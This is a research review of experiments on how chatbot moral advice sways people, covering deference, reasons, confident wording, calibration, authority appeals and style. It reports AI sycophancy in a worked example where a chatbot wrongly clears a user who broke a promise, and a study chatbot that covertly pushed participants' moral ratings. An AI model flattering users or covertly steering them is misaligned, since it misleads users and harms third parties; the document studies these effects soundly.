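In one dilemma, someone has agreed to sell an old laptop to an uncle for $200, then discovers it would fetch $300 online. Participants used a slider to rate what the person should do, from −50 (the selfish option) to 50 (the altruistic one). GPT-4o wrote four sentences in favour of each option. The altruistic passage appealed to trust and integrity, and predicted that the uncle's gratitude would bring more joy than the money. The selfish passage described the higher price as a fair market opportunity, suggested uses for the extra $100 and predicted that the uncle would understand. It did not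 mention the seller's promise, which is arguably the most important consideration in the case.

The first experiment had 189 participants, who each read either altruistic or selfish advice on six dilemmas. Some believed the advice came from ChatGPT, and others that it came from Frederick Shields, a man with a PhD in philosophy. Those who read selfish advice gave answers roughly 13 points more selfish than those who read altruistic advice. The supposed source made no significant difference, although participants rated the philosopher as more reliable than the chatbot (57.6 versus 51.1 out of 100). Because everybody received advice, the experiment didn't measure how far each passage moved people from the answer they would have given alone.

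In the second experiment, 490 participants answered a dilemma both before and after receiving advice. After their first answer, they tried out AdviceAI, which was GPT-4o instructed to be either very useful or useless. When one participant asked about teammates who weren't doing their share of a group project, the useless version suggested daily interpretive dance and at least three varieties of potted plant. On a scale from −50 to 50, participants rated the quality of the useless version's advice at −33, compared with 38 for the useful version. AdviceAI then appeared to give advice on the dilemma they had answered at the start, but this advice was actually one of the passages from the first experiment.

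The following changes are calculated from the published statistical model. Positive numbers are shifts towards the altruistic option.

| Earlier advice from AdviceAI | Change after altruistic advice | Change after selfish advice |
|---|---|---|
| Useful | +6 | −18 |
| Useless | +11 | −18 |

The gap between the effects of altruistic and selfish advice was about 24 points for the useful adviser and 29 for the useless one, and the difference was not significant. The upper end of a 95% interval calculated from the published standard error is about 5 points more influence for the useful adviser. Without feedback, Jones and colleagues' students barely noticed that an assistant had always been wrong. Landes's participants did know that the useless adviser was terrible, but its advice influenced them just as much as the useful adviser's.

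People might have followed the advice because they found its reasons convincing, since the adviser's record did not explain their deference. The third experiment tested this with 663 participants, who all used the useful version of AdviceAI and received the selfish recommendation. One group saw it with the reasons from the earlier experiments. Another saw it followed by a neutral retelling of the dilemma, which kept the length similar but added no reasons. The third group saw it with absurd reasons, such as that laptops can become sentient and may feel underappreciated if sold for only $200, and that fortune-telling squirrels predict fame for whoever takes the higher price.

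| Reasons given for the selfish recommendation | Average change |
|---|---|
| Good reasons | about −10 |
| No reasons | −7 |
| Absurd reasons | +7 |

Adding good reasons to a recommendation made no statistically significant difference to how much it persuaded people. A rough 95% interval for the difference, calculated from the test statistics, runs from −1 to 7 points, so good reasons may have helped a little. Participants' own reports suggested that the reasons mattered more than this, since they said the advice with good reasons was better supported and had made them rethink their answers more. The published averages imply the figure of −10.

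### The "seems good enough" heuristic

Landes and colleagues propose that people check moral advice for signs that something is badly wrong and defer to it if they find none. They call this a "seems good enough" heuristic and compare it to skimming a computer program or routine email written by a chatbot, checking only that it won't obviously backfire. The proposal accounts for all three results. An adviser's record has little effect because people check the answer in front of them. Good reasons add little because the answer only has to pass this check, which it fails if the reasons are absurd.

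If this is right, users will catch blatantly flawed answers and miss most of those with less obvious flaws. Other features might also make flaws harder to notice, such as a confident tone or agreement with what the user already thinks.

The evidence for the check itself is the weakest part. Landes and colleagues had not predicted that absurd reasons would push people the other way, and they advise caution about that result. The reasons, which included a fortune-telling squirrel, were also so obviously silly that people could reject them without weighing an argument. The experiment did not include a plausible but mistaken reason, such as that a spoken agreement is never binding, so it can't show how bad a reason must be before people notice. In Park and colleagues' experiment, far fewer people reported a planted omission than a planted contradiction, which suggests that people often miss subtle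 flaws. The selfish laptop passage may be an example, since it persuaded people without mentioning the promise. To test this, researchers would need to compare it with a version that does.

The backfire doesn't show good judgement either. A silly argument for selling the laptop online is not evidence that the owner should keep the promise, so participants who recognised the nonsense had a reason to ignore it and stay with their first answer. Instead, on average, they shifted towards keeping the promise.

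It is also uncertain whether people who followed the bare recommendation were deferring to it. A participant who reads "sell the laptop for more money" can easily think of a use for an extra $100, and may find that reason convincing. The evidence against this explanation is that participants reported that the advice with good reasons raised more considerations they had not thought of, yet it was not significantly more persuasive. But the new considerations may have been minor. A better test would use dilemmas in which few people think of the decisive reason by themselves.

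Finally, the third experiment compared mediocre reasons with text about squirrels that gave no reasons. It used only selfish advice, which participants in the first experiment had rated at 39 out of 100 for quality, compared with 79 for the altruistic advice. Stronger reasons might have made more difference.

### Advice as relief from a dilemma

Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023), in *ChatGPT’s inconsistent moral advice influences users’ judgment*, reached a similar result with a different explanation. In December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT was released, they asked it several times, in different words, whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. It sometimes argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against it. They then showed US residents one of these answers before asking them about a trolley problem. In the footbridge version, where saving five people means pushing a stranger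 to his death, a majority (63%) approved of pushing him after ChatGPT had argued for the sacrifice, compared with 25% after it had argued against.

This left open whether it was the arguments that had persuaded people. In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025) repeated the footbridge experiment with 1,269 participants. They used two of the old ChatGPT answers and deleted the argument from half of the copies, leaving only the recommendation. They also told some participants that the advice came from a "moral advisor". The table shows how many participants approved of pushing the stranger.

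| Supposed source | Argument included | Approved after advice to push | Approved after advice not to push |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Yes | 70% | 27% |
| ChatGPT | No | 77% | 23% |
| Moral adviser | Yes | 75% | 18% |
| Moral adviser | No | 78% | 19% |

Removing the argument did not significantly change the influence of either source. For ChatGPT, the gap between the two kinds of advice was wider without an argument (54 points) than with one (43 points). Like the laptop experiments, this experiment measured persuasion and had no correct answers to score participants against.

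Krügel and colleagues suggest that people find moral dilemmas burdensome because every option is bad, so they welcome any advice that offers a way out and justify following it afterwards. Their evidence comes from participants who followed the advice, then rated it and its source on a scale from 0 to 6. Those who thought a reasoned answer came from ChatGPT gave its source less moral authority than those who thought it came from a moral adviser (2.79 versus 3.19), but they rated the same answer as more plausible (4.31 versus 3.79). The researchers think that the ChatGPT group couldn't credit a chatbot with moral authority, so they told themselves that its advice made sense.

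Those ratings may also reflect lower expectations of a chatbot, which could make people more impressed when it produces a decent paragraph. The researchers did not measure distress or relief, and the abstract of the published version, *Justification optional*, says only that advice "might" offer an easy way out. Still, rationalisation could also affect the results of other studies. In a doctoral dissertation at the University of Regensburg, Wolff found that people were more likely to revise a moral decision if they considered the advice helpful. This seems to conflict with the laptop experiments, where opinions of the adviser did not matter. But Landes and colleagues varied the adviser's quality themselves, while Wolff's correlation could arise because people call advice helpful once they have followed it.

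The two explanations make different predictions. If people want relief, they should follow advice more readily when a decision feels harder, whatever the advice's quality. If they apply a "good enough" check, advice should also influence them in easy cases but should fail when it is absurd. The squirrel result counts against the idea that people accept any advice. Most participants in the laptop experiments were also probably not in much distress. Those who read good reasons or none started at an average of 25 on the scale from −50 to 50, well towards the altruistic side, and they still moved.

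How difficult people find a judgement seems to affect whether they reverse it after reading counterarguments. Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*, asked 130 people in Japan to judge two trolley problems and then showed them GPT-4o's arguments for the opposite view. In the switch version, where saving five people means diverting the trolley towards one, 32% reversed their judgement, compared with 37% in the footbridge version. People who had found the judgement difficult were more likely to reverse it in both versions. In the switch version, people with little confidence in their first answer were also more likely to reverse it.

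These results fit the idea of relief, though people who find a judgement hard may also start nearer the middle of the scale, where a small shift is enough to change sides. The experiment had no control group that answered twice without a counterargument. The experimenter also reminded participants of their first answer and had them read the counterargument aloud, which could have pressured them to change their answer. Tamura and colleagues had expected fewer reversals in the footbridge case, because people react to it more emotionally, but the difference between the cases was not significant.

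Another Japanese experiment did find such a difference. Ikeda (2024), in *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas*, gave 1,814 people advice written by GPT-4 and compared them with 111 people who had answered an earlier survey without advice. The advice changed judgements in the switch case but had no significant effect in the footbridge case, where Krügel and colleagues had found large effects. Part of the discrepancy may arise because Krügel's group analysed only participants who could correctly say afterwards who had advised them and what the advice was, which in 2023 was 767 of 1,851. People who follow advice may remember it better, in which case this filter would exaggerate the advice's influence.

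### Why stated distrust gives little protection

People often say they distrust moral advice from machines. *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian* (Myers and Everett, 2025) reports four experiments with 2,604 participants in total. Participants trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones, and they trusted both less when the advice was utilitarian, meaning it aimed for the best overall outcome even if this required harming someone. Even participants who agreed with an AI adviser's decision expected to disagree with it in future more often than with a human adviser. The experiments measured attitudes to advisers in set dilemmas and did not test whether anyone followed the advice.

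In *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026), 6,896 participants from 12 countries generally trusted human advisers more than AI ones, but still tended to move their own judgements towards the AI's advice. This was especially so when the advice was deontological, meaning that it appealed to duties and rules. Differences in how much people trust AI don't seem to explain much of its influence. General trust in AI did not predict who changed sides in Tamura and colleagues' experiment, and Ikeda found no relation between trust in AI and susceptibility to its advice.

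One possible explanation, in the spirit of "good enough", is that people distrust chatbots in general but judge each answer by what is on the screen. Distrust could still be useful if it made people read more critically, but none of these studies tested whether distrustful readers find more flaws.

Participants in the 2023 trolley experiments thought that the advice had influenced them less than it had influenced others. While 80% said that they would have made the same judgement without it, only 67% thought this was true of the other participants. The share who admitted to being influenced, about 20%, is close to the minimum implied by the results. If 63% approve of pushing the stranger after one kind of advice and 25% after the other, the advice must have changed the answers of at least about 19% of people, assuming that equal numbers saw each kind and that the approval rate without advice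 lies between the two.

A better indication is what participants said they would have decided on their own. If they could discount the advice, these imagined answers should have been the same whichever advice they had read, but they followed it almost as closely as the real answers did. Krügel and colleagues conclude that people had adopted ChatGPT's arbitrary position as their own. Most participants in the third laptop experiment likewise reported that the advice had not affected their answer. They also rejected the idea that AdviceAI's recommendation was in itself a reason to change it, although a recommendation without reasons had moved them by 7 points.

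### Whether the changes last

If people adopt a recommendation without absorbing the reasons, the change might fade. Landes and colleagues suspect that the effects they found may be short-lived for this reason, though they did not test it. Two experiments from 2026 followed participants for two weeks.

The smaller study had 53 participants, mostly students, at the University of Hong Kong. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, asked them to rate the immorality of eight acts, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly, on a nine-point scale. After each rating, the participant talked for five minutes with a chatbot based on ByteDance's Doubao 1.5 Pro model. In four of the conversations, the chatbot secretly tried to change the rating, arguing for leniency if it was above the midpoint and for strictness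 if it was below. In the other four, it chatted about neutral subjects, such as whether the participant preferred cats or dogs.

When the chatbot argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.5 to 7.0 and was 6.8 two weeks later, among the 47 people who returned. When it argued for strictness, the average rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and then 4.7, but that result comes from only 26 people. Ratings in the neutral condition hardly changed.

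The design makes these numbers hard to interpret. When people rate something a second time, high ratings tend to fall and low ones to rise even without any argument, and the chatbot always pushed in those directions. The neutral condition averaged high and low ratings together, so this drift would largely cancel out there. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out this explanation. But their neutral conversations did not discuss the acts, so five minutes of thinking about a case might have changed some ratings without any persuasion. Participants also rated the two kinds of chatbot as equally likeable and convincing, and the researchers infer from this that they did not notice the manipulation. This is weak evidence, since a person can find a chatbot convincing and still notice that it is trying to change their moral judgement.

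Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, used a stronger design. They built two chatbots from GPT-4o, one that argued from moral rules and one from consequences. In their first experiment, 124 people judged 20 dilemmas alone. A week later, they discussed each dilemma with one of the chatbots, chosen at random, before judging it again. Two weeks after that, they judged all 20 alone again.

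The researchers estimated each person's inclinations with a method called process dissociation. In ten of the dilemmas, a harmful act produces a greater benefit, so rules and consequences conflict. In the other ten, the benefit is too small to justify the harm, so both count against the act. The usual formulas are:

U = P(reject | no conflict) − P(reject | conflict)

D = P(reject | conflict) / (1 − U)

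U is the utilitarian inclination and D is the deontological one. Someone who rejects nine of the ten acts that involve no conflict and five of the ten that do has a U of 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 and a D of 0.5 / (1 − 0.4), or about 0.83.

Each chatbot strengthened the inclination it argued for. Immediately after the conversations, the two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in deontological inclination and 0.98 in utilitarian inclination. Two weeks later, the differences were 0.53 and 0.73. These results also show persuasion rather than error detection, because neither inclination is an error.

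Lyu and colleagues take the persistence as a sign that people had internalised the arguments. But participants judged the same 20 dilemmas each time, and Teng's participants rated the same eight acts. People may therefore partly have remembered their previous verdicts, which they could do even if they had merely deferred to the recommendation. New dilemmas at the final stage would have been a better test, because people can apply a principle to an unfamiliar case only if they have absorbed it.

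Their second experiment, with 274 people in the US, partly addressed this. After the conversations, participants evaluated 11 policies that the chatbots had not discussed. A control group judged the dilemmas without a chatbot. In the group that talked to the rule-based chatbot, the increase in deontological inclination was statistically associated with less willingness to vote for each policy, including abortion rights, restrictions on firearms and the death penalty. The chatbot that argued from consequences had no such indirect effect on any of them.

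The rule-based chatbot may have taught people to reason from duties, as Lyu and colleagues believe. But opposing all 11 policies, which appeal to very different political camps, could also reflect a general tendency to say no. The formulas can't distinguish between these explanations, because a person who rejects every act in all 20 dilemmas gets a U of 0 and a D of 1, the highest possible deontological score, whatever their reasons.

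## How confident wording affects the detection of flawed moral reasoning

People who follow moral advice unless something in it looks badly wrong will miss any flaw that the wording hides. Chatbots tend to word their answers confidently. Park and colleagues examined moral reasoning from six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both since superseded. They found boosters (words or phrases that signal certainty, such as "definitely") in 23% to 36% of the outputs and hedges (ones that signal uncertainty, such as "may" or "it seems") in only 4% to 9%.

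Confident wording is different from an appeal to authority or a polished style. A chatbot sounds confident when it tells a car seller, "You definitely don't have to mention the brakes." It appeals to authority when it says, "Legal experts agree that you don't have to mention the brakes." A polished reply has a kind opening and well-written sentences. Answers often combine all three, so an experiment on confidence has to vary the confidence and hold the other two fixed.

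### Varying the tone and the errors independently

Park and colleagues studied how confident wording affects error detection in an experiment with planted errors. All 800 participants lived in the US. The scenarios came from MORALISE, a collection of pictures with short descriptions of everyday situations, which annotators had labelled morally acceptable or unacceptable. A verdict counted as correct if it matched the label, so the standard was majority opinion.

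Half of the participants were meant to see a correct verdict and half an incorrect one. The researchers planted errors in clean reasoning by deleting a sentence that the verdict depended on (an omission), reversing the claim in such a sentence (a contradiction), or adding a plausible detail that neither the picture nor the description supported (an invented detail).

GPT-4 then wrote each passage in three tones by adding marker words without changing the content. The versions were almost equally long. The markers below come from the study, but the example sentences are invented.

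| Tone | Markers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hedged | might, perhaps, seems | She didn't ask about the brakes, so perhaps he might not have to mention them. |
| Neutral | likely, probably, suggests | She didn't ask about the brakes, so he probably doesn't have to mention them. |
| Confident | definitely, certainly, without doubt | She didn't ask about the brakes, so he definitely doesn't have to mention them. |

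All three sentences have the same flaw, which is that they ignore the danger.

### Flawed reasoning behind a correct verdict

Whether people reported an error depended heavily on the verdict. The d′ values in the table are calculated from the published rates and compare each kind of flawed reasoning with clean reasoning for the same verdict.

| Verdict | Reasoning | Reported an error | Agreement (1–7) | Trust (1–7) | d′ |
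|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Clean | 4% | 5.86 | 4.45 | – |
| Correct | Omission | 31% | 5.15 | 3.72 | 1.3 |
| Correct | Contradiction | 55% | 4.62 | 3.10 | 1.9 |
| Correct | Invented detail | 51% | 4.68 | 3.02 | 1.8 |
| Incorrect | Clean | 27% | 2.54 | 1.97 | – |
| Incorrect | Omission | 48% | 2.81 | 1.98 | 0.6 |
| Incorrect | Contradiction | 82% | 2.45 | 1.55 | 1.5 |
| Incorrect | Invented detail | 78% | 2.07 | 1.43 | 1.4 |

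Participants missed every kind of planted error more often when the verdict was correct. Park and colleagues conclude that people scrutinise the reasoning less when they agree with the outcome. When the reasoning behind a correct verdict contained an omission, 42% of those who read it missed the omission and also rated their agreement or their trust at 5 or higher, compared with 11% for contradictions and 9% for invented details.

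Sensitivity (d′) was no lower for correct verdicts and may have been higher, which complicates this conclusion. People who read an incorrect verdict were more likely to report an error whether or not the researchers had planted one. This suggests that agreeing with the verdict made people more reluctant to object, but no worse at telling flawed reasoning from sound reasoning.

However, some of the 27% who objected to clean reasoning behind an incorrect verdict may have noticed a real flaw outside the three planted types, such as giving a consideration too little weight. An argument that starts from true premises, leaves out nothing important and makes no invalid step should not reach a wrong conclusion. Counting these readers' objections as false alarms would make d′ for incorrect verdicts look too low. The 4% rate is also imprecise because it comes from only about 100 people.

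### The effect of a confident tone

The results for tone were as follows.

| Verdict | Tone | Reported an error | Agreement (1–7) | Trust (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Hedged | 36.4% | 5.16 | 3.60 |
| Correct | Neutral | 38.3% | 5.11 | 3.58 |
| Correct | Confident | 31.2% | 4.97 | 3.54 |
| Incorrect | Hedged | 61.5% | 2.42 | 1.67 |
| Incorrect | Neutral | 62.3% | 2.52 | 1.78 |
| Incorrect | Confident | 52.0% | 2.46 | 1.76 |

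Compared with the neutral tone, the confident tone reduced error reports by 7 points when the verdict was correct and 10 points when it was incorrect. Reports fell for every type of planted error, especially omissions. Hedging made little difference, perhaps because the neutral version already used mildly tentative words such as "probably".

The 2025 version of the paper also concludes that confident tones inflate reliance, but average agreement and trust were almost the same in all three tones. Confident wording seems to have made people less likely to report a flaw without increasing their agreement or trust.

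The size of the effect is uncertain. If the 800 participants were split evenly among the tones, a simple calculation gives an average fall of 8.7 points, with a 95% interval from about half a point to 17 points. Park and colleagues report significant effects from a model that allows for differences between scenarios.

It is also unclear whether the confident tone made people worse at telling flawed reasoning from clean reasoning or only less willing to object. The paper describes the figures for each tone as averages over the three types of error, but they must include clean reasoning too. For correct verdicts, the three tones average 35.3%, which matches the earlier table only if clean reasoning is included. Without it, the table's average is 45.7%. The published figures therefore don't show how often people objected to clean reasoning in each tone, and nobody can calculate d′ for each tone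 without that rate. The two invented examples below both fit the averages for correct verdicts.

| Possibility | Tone | Clean reasoning reported as flawed | Flawed reasoning reported as flawed | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judgement got worse | Neutral | 4% | 50% | 1.8 |
| | Confident | 4% | 40% | 1.5 |
| People became slower to object | Neutral | 5% | 49% | 1.6 |
| | Confident | 2% | 41% | 1.8 |

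Confident wording could make readers worse at noticing flaws in moral reasoning, or it could make them more reluctant to object. Readers would miss more errors in both cases, but encouraging them to object would probably help only if they had become more reluctant to do so.

Two other features of the study's design limit what it can show about ordinary use. The researchers asked every participant directly whether the reasoning contained an error. Chatbots don't ask this, so their users probably notice fewer errors than the participants did. The researchers also varied confidence only by inserting words, but a chatbot can sound sure of itself in other ways, such as never mentioning an alternative.

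### Why readers take confidence as a sign of knowledge

A mechanic who says "it's definitely the master cylinder" has usually found the fault, and one who hasn't found it will often say so. Customers also stop believing a mechanic who is repeatedly confident but wrong. When people behave like this, it is reasonable to treat confidence as a sign of knowledge, but the sign is useful only if confident statements are right more often than tentative ones.

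Suppose a chatbot answers 100 easy questions and 100 hard ones, and uses "clearly" in every answer. It gets 90 of the easy questions and 60 of the hard ones right. A user who has mostly asked easy questions learns that "clearly" means a 90% chance of being right. This user expects 10 wrong answers to the hard questions but gets 40.

The shared wording also affects how the user responds to a doubt. Suppose something in an answer bothers the user, and such doubts arise three times as often with wrong answers as with right ones.

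| | Easy question | Hard question |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the answer is wrong, before the doubt | 10% | 40% |
| Odds of wrong to right, before the doubt | 1 to 9 | 2 to 3 |
| Odds of wrong to right, after the doubt | 3 to 9 | 6 to 3 |
| Chance that the answer is wrong, after the doubt | 25% | 67% |

If accepting a flawed answer is as bad as rejecting a sound one, users should ignore their doubts on easy questions and act on them on hard ones. But if the chatbot writes "clearly" in every answer, a user who relies on that word will treat every question as easy and accept the answer. This user still notices flaws but is less willing to act on them, which is a shift in criterion with no loss of sensitivity. The wording would help if the chatbot wrote "probably" on the hard questions instead.

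In Park and colleagues' experiment, tone was unrelated to whether the reasoning was sound. Participants couldn't know this, so anyone who took confidence as a sign of knowledge was relying on an uninformative cue.

### Whether models' confidence tracks their accuracy

In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) had 11 models, including GPT-4o, o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, answer questions and state how likely they were to be right. The models' average confidence was 88%, but they were right 79% of the time. Higher confidence was associated with higher accuracy, so the stated figures carried some information.

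The models' stated confidence was least reliable on hard questions. In one task, they estimated how long a person would live, given the person's sex and current age. On average, they put the chance of being within one year of the truth at 34%, but the true chance was 10%. On easy science questions, most of the models were underconfident. People show the same pattern, which psychologists call the hard-easy effect. A model's confidence is therefore most inflated on the questions where users are most likely to need help.

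Michael and colleagues tested models, not users, and asked for numbers, which chatbots rarely give unprompted. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) studied phrases in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*. They had GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models from Meta answer exam questions in five languages, adding to each answer a hedge such as "I think it's" or a booster such as "It's definitely". GPT-4o was wrong in 15% of the answers that contained a booster, and the Llama models in 39% and 49%. GPT-4o was slightly more accurate with a booster than without one, but the Llama models were not, so their confident phrases were as uninformative as the tones in Park and colleagues' experiment.

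### Reliance on confident answers across languages

The same researchers then measured how much people relied on AI replies. They recruited 45 bilingual people for each of three languages (French, German and Japanese) and also tested everyone in English. Participants saw a difficult geography question, such as what the capital of Kiribati is, with only the opening words of an AI system's reply. They then chose whether to use the reply or look up the answer later.

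| Language | Relied on replies with boosters | GPT-4o's answers with boosters that were wrong | Estimated risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 66% | 11% | 7.5% |
| French | 55% | 16% | 8.7% |
| German | 62% | 15% | 9.6% |
| Japanese | 79% | 15% | 11.7% |

The last column multiplies the first two to estimate how often a person would rely on a confidently worded answer that is wrong. GPT-4o hedged more in Japanese than in the other languages, in keeping with Japanese usage. However, participants relied on hedged replies more in Japanese than in English, so the extra hedges gave Japanese speakers less protection.

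This experiment measured reliance based on wording alone. Participants never saw the answers, so they could not detect errors. The multiplication is valid only if people accept wrong answers as readily as right ones. That is too pessimistic when they know something about the subject, because they can then reject some wrong answers even if the wording is confident.

A medical study came closer to measuring detection, because the cases had right answers. In *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), participants diagnosed breast cancer with an AI aid that displayed its confidence. High confidence slightly raised their trust and caused a small but significant drop in performance, which the researchers attribute to overreliance. When the aid displayed low confidence, participants trusted it and agreed with it less, and took longer to make a diagnosis.

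### Why moral questions may be different

These results may not carry over to moral questions. Few people know the capital of Kiribati, so the trivia participants had little besides the wording to go on. Most people have some convictions about promises and danger, so a confident tone might influence them less. But it might influence them more, since they can't look up the answer to a moral question later.

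Confident words can also mean something different in moral language. Someone who answers a factual question with "It's definitely Tarawa" is saying how sure they are. With "It's definitely wrong to keep quiet", the speaker may be doing that too, but may also be expressing how strongly they disapprove. A reader could find this sincere or preachy without concluding anything about how much the speaker knows.

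It isn't clear what a model's confidence should track on contested questions. One candidate is the share of people who would give the same answer. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) found that models that often chose the same option as people did not necessarily match how divided people were. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), a study of how models allocate scarce resources, found that models can seem to agree with people in clear cases and diverge sharply in contested ones. It also cites earlier work in which models were more decisive than people about moral dilemmas. This pattern resembles the hard-easy effect, except that it involves disagreement rather than difficulty. But a minority view can be correct, so confidence on a question that divides people is not itself a normative error.

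The experiment by Park and colleagues remains the most relevant evidence. It suggests that confident wording hides some flaws in moral reasoning, at least when people judge other people's situations and have nothing at stake.

### Appeals to authority

Chatbots also appeal to authority, usually without giving readers a way to check. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) studied 489,283 answers from real conversations with ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity. Among answers that made a checkable claim or recommendation, 31.9% invoked research, reports, experts or another outside authority, but only 1.33% contained a web address.

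A language model classified users' replies in the conversations as accepting the answer, checking it (for example by asking for a source) or challenging it, and 28.7% were checks or challenges. Appeals to authority and expressions of uncertainty were both generally associated with more checking and more challenging. The conversations therefore don't support the idea that appeals to authority discourage questions by suggesting that somebody competent has already checked the answer. Uncertainty was the only cue that favoured checking over challenging, and the difference was small.

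These associations don't show what effect the wording had, because chatbots may mention experts mainly on subjects that users already have doubts about. The analysis also excluded users who read an answer and never replied. It measured whether users questioned an answer, not whether they were right to, and it did not examine moral questions separately.

### Polish and the ratings of moral advice

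Several experiments have found that people rate models' moral advice highly. The best known, by Danica Dillion and colleagues, compared GPT-4o with Kwame Anthony Appiah, a philosopher who writes the advice column "The Ethicist" in the *New York Times*. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 people rated advice on 50 ethical dilemmas without being told that some of it came from a machine. They rated GPT-4o's advice as more morally correct, trustworthy and thoughtful than Appiah's, with no significant difference in nuance. In a companion study, 501 US adults rated GPT-3.5's moral explanations slightly higher than explanations by other participants.

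These ratings measure how good GPT-4o's advice seems, but they can't establish that it is correct because the raters had no answer key. A rating of "morally correct" shows that the rater agrees, and research on detection is still trying to find out whether ordinary readers can recognise wrong moral advice. Park and colleagues' participants rated their agreement with correct verdicts at an average of 5.15 out of 7 when the reasoning lacked a crucial step, compared with 5.86 when it was complete. If GPT-4o had left out an important consideration, its ratings might have been only slightly lower.

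The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus makes a similar objection in Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist*. He sees no reason to consider the average judgement of casual raters more reliable than Appiah's, because Appiah may have thought for a long time before reaching an answer that a quick reader finds hard to accept. In the same article, Christian Terwiesch of the Wharton School says that the appeal of a model's moral advice is hard to separate from its delivery.

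Dillion and colleagues found that GPT-4o used more moral and more positive language than Appiah, which could explain some but not all of its advantage. In a study by Terwiesch and colleagues, GPT-4 had learned to imitate Appiah's columns, and raters found no significant difference in the value of the advice. That fits the idea that style matters, but the two studies used different models and different raters, so we can't tell from them how much it matters.

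A similar dispute concerns an earlier experiment. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024), 299 US adults rated moral evaluations without knowing who had written them. They rated GPT-4's evaluations above those of university students for virtue, intelligence and trustworthiness. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025), attributes the higher ratings to the style of the evaluations.

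Polished wording can also affect how well people think they understand an answer. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026), a discussion of how AI affects people's judgement of their own knowledge, describes research in which longer explanations made users more confident in AI answers but no better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. It suggests that people struggle to tell whether they have understood an explanation or merely read a fluent one. However, explanations can help when they make it easy to see how the model's reasoning differs from the reader's own.

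### Matching the style to the gravity of the dilemma

People trust different styles in different situations. *New research reveals how humans judge the moral minds of artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) describes an experiment by Lianshan Zhang and Mei Yin Zhao with 447 participants in China, mostly young, urban and well educated. Each participant first chatted with a bot about personal stress for about six minutes. The bot was warm and used emojis with some participants, and was formal, logical and efficient with others.

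Participants then read a moral dilemma that either did or did not involve a risk of death. The bot gave a scripted recommendation that either accepted harm for a greater good or refused to cause harm. Style alone had little effect on whether participants saw the bot as a moral agent or as capable of moral feeling. They generally trusted the warm bot more when the stakes were low, but attributed more moral agency and feeling to the formal bot when lives were at stake, particularly if it recommended accepting harm.

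Zhang and Zhao measured impressions and trust. Neither recommendation counted as wrong, so the experiment can't show whether a fitting style makes errors harder to notice. It does suggest that a warm manner is not always an advantage. A chatbot discussing failing brakes may seem more trustworthy if it sounds serious, whether it recommends disclosing the problem or staying silent.

### When assertiveness lowers trust

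Very assertive wording can also reduce trust. Witten (2025) reports in *AAU Research* on a master's thesis at Aalborg University in which 24 people asked a ChatGPT-based chatbot 20 yes/no questions about subjects such as health and geography. Confident answers generally increased trust, especially in the chatbot's competence. But some participants became sceptical when it sounded too sure, particularly if it couldn't support its claims. One said, "If it was too assertive, I lost trust immediately." Others found it more honest when it admitted uncertainty.

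The thesis had too few participants to show how common this reaction is, but Rathi and colleagues point to a similar pattern. People tend to rely on plain answers, such as "The answer is...", even more than on answers with boosters. "He doesn't have to mention the brakes" may therefore be more persuasive than "he definitely doesn't have to mention the brakes". If so, removing words like "definitely" from a chatbot's answers would not alone make its users more careful.

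Users can lose trust in an assertive chatbot without getting better at detecting its errors. If assertive answers are wrong no more often than others, people who distrust them will reject more bad advice but also more good advice. Hedging can help users tell good advice from bad only if the model hedges more often when it is likely to be wrong.

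## How agreement and flattery replace checking

The man selling his car wants to hear that he can keep quiet about the brakes. He has a reason to look for mistakes in a chatbot's answer if it tells him to disclose the fault, but he can stop reading if it tells him he needn't. Even people with nothing at stake behave a little like this. In the planted-error experiment, readers missed more flaws in the reasoning when the verdict was correct, and they trusted answers more when they agreed with them, even if the reasoning was flawed.

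Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. A sycophantic model gives users the conclusions they want whether or not they are right, so its errors tend to be in the conclusions users are least inclined to check.

### A broken promise, told from one side

Suppose a woman promised to look after her brother's children on Saturday so that he could work an extra shift. On Friday night she cancelled because she was tired, and he lost the shift. She asks a chatbot whether she was wrong, writing that she has been exhausted for weeks, that she told her brother she couldn't babysit this time, and that he shouted at her. The chatbot replies that she wasn't wrong, because looking after herself isn't selfish, and adds that her brother seems to take her help for granted.

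Almost everyone would agree that she owes him an apology. The chatbot's reply misses this, partly because she never mentioned the promise or the lost shift. The only reason it gives is true but doesn't support its conclusion, since she could have looked after herself without cancelling the night before. Its remark about her brother is a guess, because the chatbot has never heard from him.

Suppose a woman asks an AI about a dispute with her brother, and it wrongly sides with her because her account left something out. She is in the best position to catch the error, since she knows what she left out and the AI doesn't. But if she catches it, she will have to apologise. Her brother would see the problem at once, but he will probably never read the answer.

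Her brother also suffers most of the harm if she misses the error. Suppose the chatbot is right half the time when it clears someone of blame, so that only the stakes affect how readily she should reject its answer. A needless apology would harm her by 1 unit, in hurt pride. A missing apology would harm her by 1 unit and her brother by 3. If the benefits of correct decisions are set to zero for simplicity, the formula given earlier gives a threshold of 1/4 when she counts the harm to both of them. She should then reject the answer unless the evidence favours it by more than four to one. If she counts only the harm to herself, the threshold is 1, so she will accept many answers that she ought to reject.

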